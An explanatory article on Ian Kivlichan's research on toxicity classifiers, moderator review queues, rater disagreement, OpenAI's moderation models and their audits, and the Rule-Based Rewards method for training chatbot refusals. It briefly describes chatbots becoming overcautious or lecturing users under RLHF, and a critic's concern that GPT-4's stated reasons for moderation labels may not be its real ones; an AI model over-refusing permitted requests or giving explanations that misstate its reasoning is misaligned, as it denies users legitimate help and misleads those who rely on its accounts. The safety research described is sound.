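# Ian Kivlichan's work on content moderation and rule-based rewards

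## From quantum simulation to comment moderation at Jigsaw, 2017 to 2022

Ian Kivlichan is a machine-learning researcher who has worked on harmful text at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, and then at OpenAI. He came to the subject from physics, where he studied how quantum computers could simulate electrons. His papers on harmful text cover classifiers, which are models that score existing text, and training that shapes what a language model writes. The Jigsaw papers are about classifiers, and his work at OpenAI covers both.

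### Scores, thresholds and rewards

A moderation classifier gives a comment a score between 0 and 1 for each kind of harm. The platform picks a threshold and flags comments that score above it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 comments are toxic and that the classifier flags 60, of which 40 are toxic. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of toxic comments that are flagged, 40 out of 50, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.73, and drops sharply if either is low.

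Raising the threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall, so any single pair of figures depends on the threshold the platform chose. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, removes that dependence by covering every threshold. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the share of toxic comments, 0.05 in this example. A related measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, however rare toxic comments are.

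Calibration is separate from ranking. In a calibrated classifier, about 70% of the comments that score 0.7 break the policy. Halving every score would not change the ranking or the AUPRC, but the classifier would no longer be calibrated, because about 70% of the comments scored 0.35 would break the policy.

The second approach starts with a language model already trained on a large body of text. Developers fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model then scores the language model's answers, and training adjusts the language model toward answers that score well. Rule-Based Rewards, the OpenAI method that Kivlichan co-authored, adds a second score, computed from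 written rules, to the reward model's score.

### From physics to Jigsaw

In his early papers, Kivlichan studied how large a quantum computer would have to be to do useful chemistry and physics. *On the complexity of implementing Trotter steps* (2022) cites one of them, a first-author paper from 2017 on the computing resources needed to simulate many-body physics in real space. *Improved Fault-Tolerant Quantum Simulation of Condensed-Phase Correlated Electrons via Trotterization* (Kivlichan, Gidney and colleagues, 2019) showed that an error-corrected machine with a few hundred thousand physical qubits could simulate, in under an hour, electron systems beyond the reach of classical computers. The method breaks the simulation into many short, simple steps and reduces the resources each step needs. His most cited work from these years is a 2019 review of quantum chemistry on quantum computers,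 which accounted for 748 of the 1,521 citations that Exaly's *List of Publications by Year* (2024) credited to him.

The July 2020 version of the simulation paper lists his affiliations as Google Research and Harvard's physics department. His first listed paper on abusive language is from the same year. The bibliography page *Ian D. Kivlichan* records it as a Jigsaw entry in EVALITA, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology, and from 2021 his papers list Jigsaw as his employer. The same bibliography has two OpenAI titles for 2024, the o1 system card and the Rule-Based Rewards paper. ML Anthology's page *Kivlichan, Ian* lists him sixth of ten authors on the Rule-Based Rewards paper. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, lists him first of nine workshop organizers on its page *Next Generation of AI Safety*.

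General searches for his name bring up joint papers and author lists, and no talk, interview or essay in which he speaks for himself.

### Perspective API

Jigsaw's best-known product is Perspective API, a free service that scores comments sent to it by websites. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the conversation. The service also scores attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack, and it covers 18 languages. Publishers use the scores to warn people as they type, help moderators sort comments, or let readers filter what they see.

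The service opened in 2017 and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* by Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026). They found 241 papers that use or study it, many of which used its scores to measure political incivility on social media or the toxicity of text written by language models. The service will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which cites advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool.

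Researchers who relied on the scores had trouble interpreting them. Perspective API's archived home page, *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, describes the score as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. But Jigsaw normalized the scores against a dataset split evenly between toxic and harmless comments, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, and real comment sections don't have that split. They also note that the public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the instructions for raters (the people paid to label comments) required only one of the two. And Jigsaw retrained the model without assigning version numbers. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%.

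Kivlichan has published research related to Perspective, but none of the eleven titles in his bibliography describes its production model. The Italian entry drew in part on the same technology, according to Jigsaw's *Research* page. His main contributions in this area concern how a platform should use a score and whose judgment the score reflects.

### Dividing the comments between a model and a moderator

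Large platforms get far more comments than their moderators can read, so a classifier commonly ranks the comments by toxicity score and moderators start at the top. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Kivlichan, Zi Lin, Jeremiah Liu and Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw asked whether that is the best use of the moderators' time. The first three contributed equally.

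Their setup fixes a review fraction, α, the share of all comments that moderators have time to read. Each comment gets the classifier's estimate p of the probability that it is toxic, and a review score that decides its place in the queue. The moderator reviews the top α of the queue, and the classifier's label is used for the rest. The setup assumes the moderator is an "oracle" who always gives the correct label.

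The usual measures grade the classifier by itself, so the team defined new ones for the pair. Review Efficiency is the share of comments sent to the moderator that the classifier would have got wrong. Reading a comment that the classifier had already judged correctly changes nothing, so the accuracy of the whole system is

OC-Acc(α) = Acc + α × RE(α)

where Acc is the classifier's own accuracy, RE is Review Efficiency and OC stands for "oracle-model collaborative". To take invented figures, let a classifier be right on 92% of 10,000 comments, and let moderators have time for 500. If 40% of those 500 are classifier errors, the moderators correct 200 comments and the accuracy of the system rises to 94%. If only 10% are errors, the same hours of work lift it to 92.5%.

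Accuracy is a weak metric here because toxic comments are rare. They make up 2.5% of one of the datasets, so a classifier that never flags anything would be right 97.5% of the time. The team therefore preferred collaborative versions of AUROC and AUPRC, which vary the classifier's threshold while keeping the comments sent to the moderator fixed.

They then compared two ways of ordering the queue. Toxicity-based review ranks comments by p, so the ones that look most toxic come first. Uncertainty-based review ranks them by p × (1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

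An invented example shows why uncertainty-based review might work better. A classifier gives comments calibrated toxicity scores and flags those above 0.5. A moderator who reads 100 comments scored 0.95 would correct about 5 mistakes, while one who reads 100 comments scored 0.52 would correct about 48. Toxicity-based review puts the comments scored 0.95 first.

The team trained classifiers on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages written between 2004 and 2015, then tested them on held-out Wikipedia comments. To simulate a platform whose users discuss topics missing from the training data, the team also tested them on a million comments from about 50 English-language news sites. All the classifiers were built on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The simplest version used BERT's own output as p. The others used more elaborate estimates of uncertainty, such as averaging ten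 separately trained copies (a deep ensemble) or running one model ten times with parts of it randomly switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). The team tested review fractions from 0.1% to 20%.

The classifiers performed much worse on news comments than on Wikipedia comments, but their accuracy didn't reflect this. The simplest model's AUROC fell from 0.973 on Wikipedia to 0.780 on the news sites, while its accuracy rose from 92% to 96%, mostly because there were fewer toxic comments to miss in the news data.

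Prioritizing comments for review by the model's uncertainty worked better than prioritizing them by predicted toxicity. On the Wikipedia comments, this switch improved collaborative AUROC more than any change of model did, at every review fraction tested. Kivlichan and colleagues reported overall gains of more than 30 percentage points in Review Efficiency, about 0.01 in collaborative AUROC and about 0.05 in collaborative AUPRC. For a platform, re-sorting a review queue also takes far less computation than training ten models.

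The abstract's claim that uncertainty-based review "consistently outperforms" toxicity-based review is a little strong. On the news comments, with ordinary training, toxicity-based review became more efficient once moderators could read about 2% of the comments. The classifiers wrongly flagged harmless comments more often than they missed toxic ones, so reviewing the highest-scoring comments first eventually turned up many errors. Measured by accuracy, toxicity-based review also did better on Wikipedia when moderators could read more than a tenth of the comments. The case for uncertainty-based review is strongest when moderators can read only a small share of comments, as is usual on large platforms.

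Uncertainty-based review also depends on calibration. A classifier that has learned to treat a reclaimed slur as a sure sign of abuse will give a friendly comment a score of 0.95, and reviewers will see that mistake last because the classifier seems certain. The team raised this danger, reporting that focal loss, a training method that concentrates on hard examples, improved the classifiers' predictions but made their uncertainty less useful for finding their errors.

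A score calibrated for one mix of comments can be wrong for another. Jigsaw normalized Perspective against the kind of dataset that is split evenly between toxic and harmless comments. If scores were exactly right for such a dataset, then on a news site where 2.5% of comments are toxic, a comment scored 0.52 would be toxic about 3% of the time, and one scored 0.95 about 33% of the time. Comments equally likely to be toxic or harmless would score near 0.975. A moderator reading comments scored around 0.5 would see almost only harmless ones, and recalibrating the scores would help more than any reordering of the queue.

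The formula p × (1 − p) also weights both kinds of error equally. If missing a threat does ten times the harm of wrongly removing a harmless comment, the sensible threshold for removal drops from 0.5 to about 0.09, and the comments most worth a moderator's time are those scored near 0.09. Where the law or a platform's rules require a person to approve each removal, a queue built only on uncertainty would leave the most obvious abuse online. Kivlichan and colleagues suggested a mixture of high-toxicity and high-uncertainty comments for that situation.

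The experiments were computational and involved no real moderators. They assumed a perfect moderator, but people who read difficult comments all day get tired and disagree with each other. The assumption also requires each comment to have one correct label.

### Whose label counts

A year later, Goyal, Kivlichan, Rosen and Vasserman (2022) tested that assumption in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*. An outside company recruited three pools of raters in the United States, aged 18 to 35: people who identify as African American, people who identify as LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who identify as neither. Five raters from each pool labeled each of 25,500 news comments, which produced 382,500 sets of ratings. A third of the comments were chosen without regard to identity, a third because they mentioned African Americans, and a third because they mentioned LGBTQ people.

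The table gives the odds that the control pool would apply a label, relative to each of the other pools. A figure below 1 means that the control raters were less likely to apply the label than the other pool. The last column gives the share of comments on which a pool's average rating differed from the control average by at least one point, on scales of three or four points.

| Label | Control relative to LGBTQ pool | Control relative to African American pool | Comments with a gap of a point or more (LGBTQ / African American) |
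|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.957 | 0.986 (not significant) | 12.5% / 12.4% |
| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 | 6.2% / 5.7% |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 | 8.5% / 8.5% |
| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 | 0.8% / 0.8% |
| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 | 0.4% / 0.5% |

Most of these differences are statistically significant but small. The largest are for threats, which are so rare that these differences affect few comments. The African American raters were slightly less likely than the control pool to call a comment an insult, so the two specialized pools did not simply object to more.

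The average differences look small partly because the raters disagreed in both directions, and the disagreements cancelled out. One comment called homosexuality a deviation from normal behavior, and every LGBTQ rater but no control rater marked it toxic. Another attacked the bigotry of blaming a man's alleged conduct on his being gay, and four of the five control raters but no LGBTQ rater marked it toxic. Perspective gave the two comments similar scores, 0.74 and 0.77. Both come from the hundred comments with the widest gaps, so they are not typical. Still, 71% of the comments with a gap of a point or more mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those with no gap. With five ratings per pool, some gaps will arise by chance, and Goyal and colleagues caution against reading the percentages in the last column as significance tests.

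They also trained a BERT classifier on each pool's labels. On HateCheck, a public test set for hate speech detection, the classifier trained on LGBTQ raters' labels reached an AUROC of 0.792, compared with 0.746 for the control version and 0.664 for Perspective. On ordinary news comments, the LGBTQ raters' version came last at 0.869, while the classifier trained on African American raters' labels scored 0.914 and Perspective scored 0.974. The African American raters' version did better than the control version on harmless comments containing the word "muslim" but worse on those containing "gay" or "queer", which suggests that labels from one affected group can't replace labels from another.

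The comparison is also circular. Ordinary crowds of raters labeled the news test set, so a classifier that learned to judge comments as LGBTQ raters do scores lower wherever those raters and the crowd disagree. Kivlichan and his coauthors proposed asking, for any score on a test set, according to whom the model performs well. They recommended specialized pools of raters for comments that mention an identity, but left open what to do when the pools disagree. The experiment covered two groups, treated identity as yes-or-no, and placed anyone who belonged to both groups in only one pool.

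Kivlichan's related papers address the same problem in dataset creation. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) and *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) recommend that dataset developers document who their raters were, how they chose them, and what platform they used. Two papers from 2023 classify the reasons raters disagree about toxicity and try to model individual raters' judgments.

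## OpenAI's moderation models, 2022 to 2024

Kivlichan helped build OpenAI's 2024 moderation model but did not write the paper on the company's original system. Todor Markov, Chong Zhang, Sandhini Agarwal, Tyna Eloundou, Teddy Lee, Steven Adler, Angela Jiang and Lilian Weng wrote that paper, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2023), which OpenAI first posted in 2022. Its acknowledgments don't mention Kivlichan. Three other people wrote OpenAI's blog post *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) and thanked him and four colleagues in it. He was the first of six authors on OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024).

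### The 2022 system

In 2022, OpenAI launched its Moderation API, which scores text for developers. The classifier behind it covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The first three had severity levels. The highest level of hate was a threat or a call for violence against a group, and the next was a derogatory stereotype or support for a hateful statement. Neutral mentions of a group were acceptable, as were hateful remarks quoted to comment on them. The classifier gave eight scores, one for each of the five categories and one each for sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and extremely graphic violence.

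Raters worked from detailed written instructions, which OpenAI revised after regular sessions on borderline cases. Harmful text is too rare for an audit of randomly sampled labels to reveal much, so for each category auditors rechecked ten texts that raters had labeled harmful and ten that the model had scored above 0.5, then calculated the raters' F1. The team also trained two models on separate halves of the data and used each to score the other half. Auditors checked a sample of the texts whose labels conflicted with the model's scores, and if more than 30% of those labels were wrong, raters relabeled all the conflicting texts.

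The harder problem was finding enough harmful text to label. Self-harm appeared in only 0.04% of sampled prompts, or one in 2,500. Markov and colleagues used active learning, which means choosing for labeling the examples from which the model is likely to learn most. The current model scored a large random pool of user text, with personal information masked, and three parallel streams drew from it:

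- a random stream, which kept part of the training data representative of real use;
- a high-score stream, which picked out text that was probably harmful;
- an uncertainty stream, which took text scored closest to 0.5.

The uncertainty stream follows the same logic as Kivlichan's 2021 review queue, except that here the human label trains the next model.

To test active learning, the team started with 6,000 labeled public examples and ran three rounds of training, adding about 2,000 user texts each time. They ran the process once with texts chosen by active learning and once with texts chosen at random. Active learning found 10 to 22 times as much harmful content, depending on the category. At the reported rates, 2,000 texts chosen by active learning would include 37 involving self-harm, compared with about two in 2,000 chosen at random.

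Active learning needs a working model to start from, and public data on self-harm was scarce. The team therefore had GPT-3 write the first examples from templates filled with random details, such as who was narrating and when the event happened. They later added 69,000 examples built on patterns like "[subject] is selfish", where the subject was a group of people in the hateful version and an object in the harmless one. These examples raised AUPRC for hate on real user text from 0.417 to 0.551. Adding 60,000 labeled samples of user text raised it to 0.843, and raised AUPRC for self-harm from 0.086 to 0.621. Large amounts of synthetic text with unchecked labels made the model worse.

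Before each release, staff red-teamed the model by searching for failures by hand. They found that it gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of the hateful examples in its training data were tweets. It could also misclassify "I hate black cats!" as hate speech. Adding more synthetic examples reduced such errors but did not remove the underlying bias. Markov and colleagues acknowledged that the word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score.

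They compared the model with Perspective API on several test sets. The figures below are AUPRC.

| Test set | Label | Perspective API | OpenAI, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | Hate | 0.691 | 0.797 |
| OpenAI's own | Violence | 0.520 | 0.737 |
| Jigsaw comments | Toxic | 0.977 | 0.930 |
| Jigsaw comments | Insult | 0.881 | 0.855 |
| Jigsaw comments | Identity hate | 0.664 | 0.689 |
| TweetEval (tweets) | Hate | 0.596 | 0.647 |
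| Stormfront (white supremacist forum) | Hate | 0.875 | 0.905 |

OpenAI's model outperformed Perspective on OpenAI's categories but did worse on toxicity as Jigsaw defines it. OpenAI had no "toxic" category, so the team had to use an approximate match. A comment that is merely rude is toxic by Jigsaw's definition but may break none of OpenAI's rules. Even training on half of Jigsaw's training data did not close the gap. A newspaper that wants to keep its comments civil could therefore do worse with OpenAI's model, even though that model is better at detecting hate. To find out, the newspaper would have to test both models on comments labeled under its own rules.

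OpenAI released its test set, and researchers still use it: *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes it as 1,680 English texts.

### Moderation with GPT-4

Changing a category in a system like this means writing new instructions, retraining raters and collecting new labels. In the 2023 post, Weng, Vik Goel and Andrea Vallone proposed having GPT-4 read the policy and apply it directly. Policy experts label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same examples using the written policy, without seeing the experts' answers. The experts then study the disagreements, ask GPT-4 to explain its labels, and rewrite any unclear parts of the policy.

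If a policy bans instructions for violence and GPT-4 flags a guide to stage combat that the experts had allowed, the experts might add an exception for performances and have GPT-4 label the examples again. They repeat this until they are satisfied with the policy. To handle large volumes of content, a company can then train a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels. OpenAI said the method cut the time for a policy change from months to hours.

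After interviewing Weng, Semafor reported that OpenAI had found GPT-4 outperformed lightly trained moderators but not experienced ones. People would still write the policies and check difficult cases. OpenAI also had a reason to reduce how much harmful text people read. Semafor noted an earlier *Time* investigation into workers in Kenya whom OpenAI had paid to label such material. Some of the workers said it had traumatized them.

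Techdirt's *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation* objected that GPT-4 might judge the same post differently on different runs, and that its explanations might not be the real reasons for its labels. It also doubted that GPT-4 could recognize users who disguise abuse as ordinary speech. OpenAI listed fewer limits, saying that training may have introduced biases and that people need to monitor and validate the results.

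A misleading explanation matters less while experts are drafting a policy, because the next round of labels should expose any bad edit it prompts. A user whose post a platform has removed has no such check, and EU law requires platforms to explain most of these decisions, as Techdirt pointed out. The method also treats the policy experts' labels as correct, but Kivlichan's work at Jigsaw had shown that groups of raters can disagree about what is toxic. Better agreement between GPT-4 and a company's experts doesn't resolve those disagreements.

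Weber, Huber and colleagues (2025) provide some outside evidence, in *Digital Guardians*, that giving a model the written rules works. They tested GPT-4o on 1,592 reader comments from German newspapers, giving it the definition of hate speech that the comments' raters had used. GPT-4o outperformed both Perspective and the OpenAI moderation model available in June 2024. It also beat a BERT classifier trained on comments from the same collection by about five percentage points on a combined measure. The two moderation services used their own definitions, so part of GPT-4o's advantage over them probably came from having the raters' definition.

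### Omni-moderation, 2024

In September 2024, Kivlichan and his coauthors announced omni-moderation, a classifier based on GPT-4o. It scores both images and text for violence, self-harm and sexual content, but only text for sexual content involving minors and the remaining categories. It also added two "illicit" categories, one for advice on wrongdoing, such as how to shoplift, and one for wrongdoing that involves violence. A classifier trained to find rude comments would miss much of this content because it can be politely worded.

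The new scores are calibrated, which is necessary for the uncertainty-based review in Kivlichan's 2021 paper. OpenAI said the scores would also stay more consistent across future models.

Omni-moderation's largest reported gains were in languages other than English. Only about 5% of the 2022 system's training samples were non-English, and Markov and colleagues said they had not rigorously evaluated it on such text. On an internal test of 40 languages, omni-moderation improved on its immediate predecessor's weighted AUPRC by 42% overall and did better in 98% of the languages. In Telugu the score rose 6.4-fold, and because AUPRC cannot exceed 1, the old score must have been below 0.16. Some of the largest multiples therefore reflect how poor the previous model was. The new model's scores in Spanish, French, Chinese and several other languages exceeded the old model's score in English.

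In English, the improvement varies by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives an AUPRC of 0.832 for harassment, up from 0.619 in the 2022 paper. The AUPRC for hate is 0.790, almost unchanged. The comparison is rough because the list of categories has changed. These figures do not measure calibration.

### Independent audits

The previous model often missed subtle hate and flagged harmless text. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024. On a set of posts containing implicit hate and stereotypes, OpenAI's service missed 53% of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. On short posts with more explicit language, it missed only 9% of the hateful posts but wrongly flagged 41% of the others. The services often relied on words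 for identity groups, such as "black", to predict hate.

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested omni-moderation and six other systems. Fasching and Lelkes generated more than 1.3 million English sentences by combining the names of 125 groups with hateful, neutral and positive phrases, to compare scores for the same wording about different groups. On the hateful sentences, the middle half of omni-moderation's scores spanned 0.747 points, the widest range of any system, compared with 0.014 for a moderation service from the French company Mistral.

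Fasching and Lelkes treat this spread as inconsistency, but some of it may follow from OpenAI's policy. OpenAI's hate category covers religion but not political labels, and hateful sentences about Christians averaged 0.814 while those about "woke people" averaged 0.417. The policy doesn't explain the results for slurs as easily. For otherwise complimentary sentences containing a racial slur for Black people, OpenAI's average scores ranged from 0.018 to 0.142, while those of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 0.855 to 0.998. A low score is appropriate in a community that has reclaimed the word, but elsewhere it would let the slur through. OpenAI's model rarely flagged positive sentences without slurs.

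*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) compared nine detectors on hate speech generated by language models. Omni-moderation and its predecessor tied with an F1 of 0.838, ahead of Perspective at 0.819 and just behind the open model TweetHate at 0.844. On text written by people, omni-moderation fell to 0.520 and TweetHate to 0.663. Nearly all the detectors also produced many false alarms on text about gay people, including a sentence saying that gay people are awesome. Becker and colleagues attributed this to the thresholds they had chosen to maximize F1. The choice of thresholds may also explain why Fasching and Lelkes saw so few false alarms from the same OpenAI model. A developer who sets a custom threshold could bring back the bias that OpenAI acknowledged in 2022.

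Tests in other languages support a narrower claim than OpenAI's 42%. Two of these tests come from teams presenting competing models. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) translated OpenAI's 2022 test set and found that omni-moderation's F1 score (out of 100) fell from 74.4 in English to an average of 68.1 in other languages. On XSafety, a set of unsafe prompts, it fell from 58.0 in English to 22.5 in other languages. But their own best model also fell by about half on XSafety, from 72.1 to 35.3, so the drop is not unique to OpenAI's model.

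In *LionGuard 2*, a paper on a filter for the Singapore government, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) reported that OpenAI's service had F1 scores of 69.7 in Malay, 66.1 in Chinese, 64.0 in Singlish (the local mixture of English with other languages) and only 7.4 in Tamil. Google's Model Armor scored 73.4 on the same Tamil texts, so the task was feasible. Tan and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.5, whereas OpenAI's internal test covered every threshold. A model that ranked Tamil texts correctly but scored them all too low would do well on OpenAI's test and badly on this one. Either way, the service would work poorly in Tamil for a developer who relies on a threshold of 0.5. Typos and random changes to letters also lowered the Singlish score from 64.0 to 52.2, a weakness that Markov and colleagues had noticed in the 2022 model.

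### The service in late 2026

OpenAI still offers omni-moderation for free. Its June 2026 information for developers describes the September 2024 version and traces the training process, including active learning and synthetic data, to the 2022 paper. Its section on bias repeats the 2022 result for synthetic examples and gives no new measurements by group.

According to OpenAI's current moderation guide, developers can request moderation scores in the same call that generates an answer. The guide's example uses omni-moderation, a classifier built on a 2024 model, to check the output of GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November 2026. A separate classifier, open only to approved organizations, checks images for child sexual abuse material.

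The guide tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block content. Even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful request. The guide also warns that developers may need to recalibrate policies based on particular scores when OpenAI updates the model, even though OpenAI promised more consistent scores in 2024.

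## How Rule-Based Rewards train a model to refuse or comply

A moderation classifier can flag a dangerous request, but a chatbot still has to reply to it. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI used written rules to train those replies. Tong Mu and Alec Helyar were equal lead authors, followed by Johannes Heidecke, Joshua Achiam, Andrea Vallone, Ian Kivlichan, Molly Lin, Alex Beutel, John Schulman and Lilian Weng. The paper does not list Kivlichan's individual contributions. Vallone and Weng also co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 post on using GPT-4 for content moderation.

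### Rules instead of general principles

In RLHF, a chatbot learns how to refuse requests by training on raters' preferences between answers. If the instructions are incomplete, raters rely on their own preferences, and the model may become overcautious or lecture its users. In one of the team's experiments, some raters favored answers to self-harm requests that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help someone in another country. Correcting this kind of behavior or changing the policy often requires relabeling old data or collecting more.

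Anthropic had already replaced some of this human labeling with a language model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 principles about harmlessness and had a model choose the better of two answers according to a randomly chosen principle. One principle favors what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". They then trained a reward model on these choices and human judgments of helpfulness.

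Mu and colleagues argued that such principles leave the AI too much discretion over what counts as harmful. A company releasing a chatbot needs to specify which requests to refuse and in what style. Mu and colleagues also wanted to avoid turning the rules into training data for a reward model, which may not learn all of them. In their method, a language model checks each answer against the rules during reinforcement learning, and the result goes directly into the reward.

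Anthropic's own results suggest that general principles work better than this criticism implies. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained a chatbot on principles that amounted to "do what's best for humanity". Crowdworkers found it nearly as harmless as one trained on the longer list, provided that its training also included human judgments of helpfulness. Detailed principles still gave finer control over specific harms. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes another drawback of general principles, which is that the model fills in their meaning from its training data, and this can introduce biases that are hard to see before release. Specific rules reduce but don't remove this problem, since a model still has to interpret words like "judgmental".

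Bai and colleagues wanted the model to explain its objections, while OpenAI's rules for most refusals call for only a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. This is a difference of policy, since OpenAI could have written a rule that required an explanation.

### From policies to propositions

The method starts with two written policies. The content policy defines which requests are unsafe, and the experimental version covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behavior policy assigns one of three kinds of answer to each category of request:

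- a hard refusal, for requests such as malware code, which apologizes briefly and declines;
- a soft refusal, for users who express a wish to harm themselves or ask how to do it, which acknowledges their distress and declines to give methods;
- compliance, for everything the policy allows, including requests that only resemble unsafe ones.

Requests to classify hateful text or to write a story in which a character dies by suicide belong in the last group. The team included such cases to prevent over-refusal.

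To find relevant prompts, the researchers trained a moderation classifier similar to OpenAI's 2022 system and collected about 6,700 conversations. Automatic labels determined which kind of answer each prompt called for, so a wrong label meant that training applied the wrong set of rules. Human labels agreed with 96% of the automatic labels for soft refusals and 90% for hard refusals, but only 85% for compliance.

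Mu and colleagues observed that language models are better at answering one narrow question than at rating an answer against a long policy. So they broke the policy into 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements such as "the answer contains a short apology" or "the answer criticizes the user's request". Rules then rank answers by which propositions are true. In a simplified version for hard refusals, a refusal that doesn't judge the user ranks first, a judgmental refusal ranks lower, and an answer that complies ranks last.

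The full version has five classes: ideal, acceptable with flaws in style, unacceptable, illogical, and containing disallowed content. An ideal soft refusal must apologize with empathy and encourage the user to seek professional help. It should not list specific resources, and this rule directly addresses the hotline problem.

A language model called the grader judges the propositions. Its prompt contains the policy, some examples and an instruction to output only "yes" or "no", and the probabilities of those two words give the probability that the proposition is true. The team used a model fine-tuned only to be helpful as the grader because it identified disallowed content more precisely.

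The researchers labeled 518 synthetic answers, called the Gold set, to tune the grader's prompts. The largest grader agreed with their labels 93.6% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the smallest. These figures may be slightly inflated, since the researchers had adjusted the prompts by hand against the same set. The largest grader was right 99.6% of the time about threatening language but only 82.9% of the time about whether an answer was complete and accurate.

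### The reward and the loss

The rule score is a weighted sum of features:

R_rbr(p, c) = Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(p, c)

Here p is the prompt and c is the completion, the model's answer. Each of the N features φᵢ(p, c) is a number calculated from the prompt and the answer, and wᵢ is its weight. Most features are the grader's probabilities for individual propositions. The other five are class probabilities, which the team calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions and normalizing the results. There are 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance.

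The total reward adds this score to the ordinary one:

R_tot(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + R_rbr(p, c)

R_rm is the score from the reward model, which in the main experiments the team had trained only on human judgments of helpfulness.

Fitting the weights requires answers whose correct ranking is already known, so the team had a model write four answers to each prompt. If the prompt called for a hard refusal, they asked for one perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, and one answer containing the disallowed content. They used automatic checks, including the propositions themselves, to confirm that each answer had the intended traits. They also used the ideal answers as examples for ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

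They then chose the weights that minimized this loss:

L(w) = (1 / |D_RBR|) Σ max(0, 1 + R_tot(p, c_b, w) − R_tot(p, c_a, w))

D_RBR is the set of synthetic comparisons, |D_RBR| is its size, and w is the list of weights. The sum covers every pair of answers to the same prompt in which c_a ranks above c_b under the policy. A pair adds nothing to the loss if the better answer scores at least one point higher than the other. Otherwise, it adds the shortfall from that one-point margin.

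Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per kind of answer were enough. Changing a rule is therefore quick, but the chatbot must go through reinforcement learning again to learn the new behavior. The team used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), to maximize the total reward rather than the reward model's score alone.

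### A worked example

Suppose a user describes feeling hopeless and asks for ways to harm themselves. Answer A acknowledges the user's distress, encourages them to speak to a professional and declines to give methods. Answer B is equally sympathetic in tone but provides the methods. The numbers below are invented, and the example uses only four propositions and no class features.

| | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
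|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an empathetic apology | +1.0 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Probability of encouraging professional help | +0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probability of judgmental language | −1.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Probability of disallowed content | −3.0 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Reward model's score, R_rm | | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| Rule score, R_rbr | | 1.35 | −2.08 |
| Total reward, R_tot | | 2.35 | 0.12 |

The rule score is 0.95 + 0.45 − 0.02 − 0.03 = 1.35 for A and 0.80 + 0.05 − 0.02 − 2.91 = −2.08 for B. Before the team adds the rule score, B leads by 1.20 points because the reward model gives a higher score to the answer that does what the user asked. The pair then adds 1 + 2.20 − 1.00 = 2.20 to the loss. After the team adds the rule score, A leads by 2.23, and the pair adds 0 to the loss.

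These weights work only with this reward model. Another reward model might rank the answers the same way but spread its scores five times as widely, giving A 5.00 and B 11.00. With the same rule scores, the totals would be 6.35 and 8.92, and training would push the chatbot toward B. Much larger weights would fix the ranking but could outweigh the reward model's useful scoring of writing quality. Fitting the weights to the combined score avoids both problems. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes the aim as enforcing the safety rules without changing the total reward more than necessary.

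Mu and colleagues tried setting the class weights by hand. With weights between −1 and 1, only 2.9% of hard refusals had the ideal style. Multiplying those weights by ten raised the share to 67.5%, compared with 76.7% for the fitted weights. The hand-set weights generally caused more over-refusal than the fitted weights, although they could make the model safer.

### How well it worked

The main experiments compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. The first received only helpfulness training. The second also learned from human safety data, for which experienced raters scored four answers to each safety prompt from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal answer. The third used Rule-Based Rewards.

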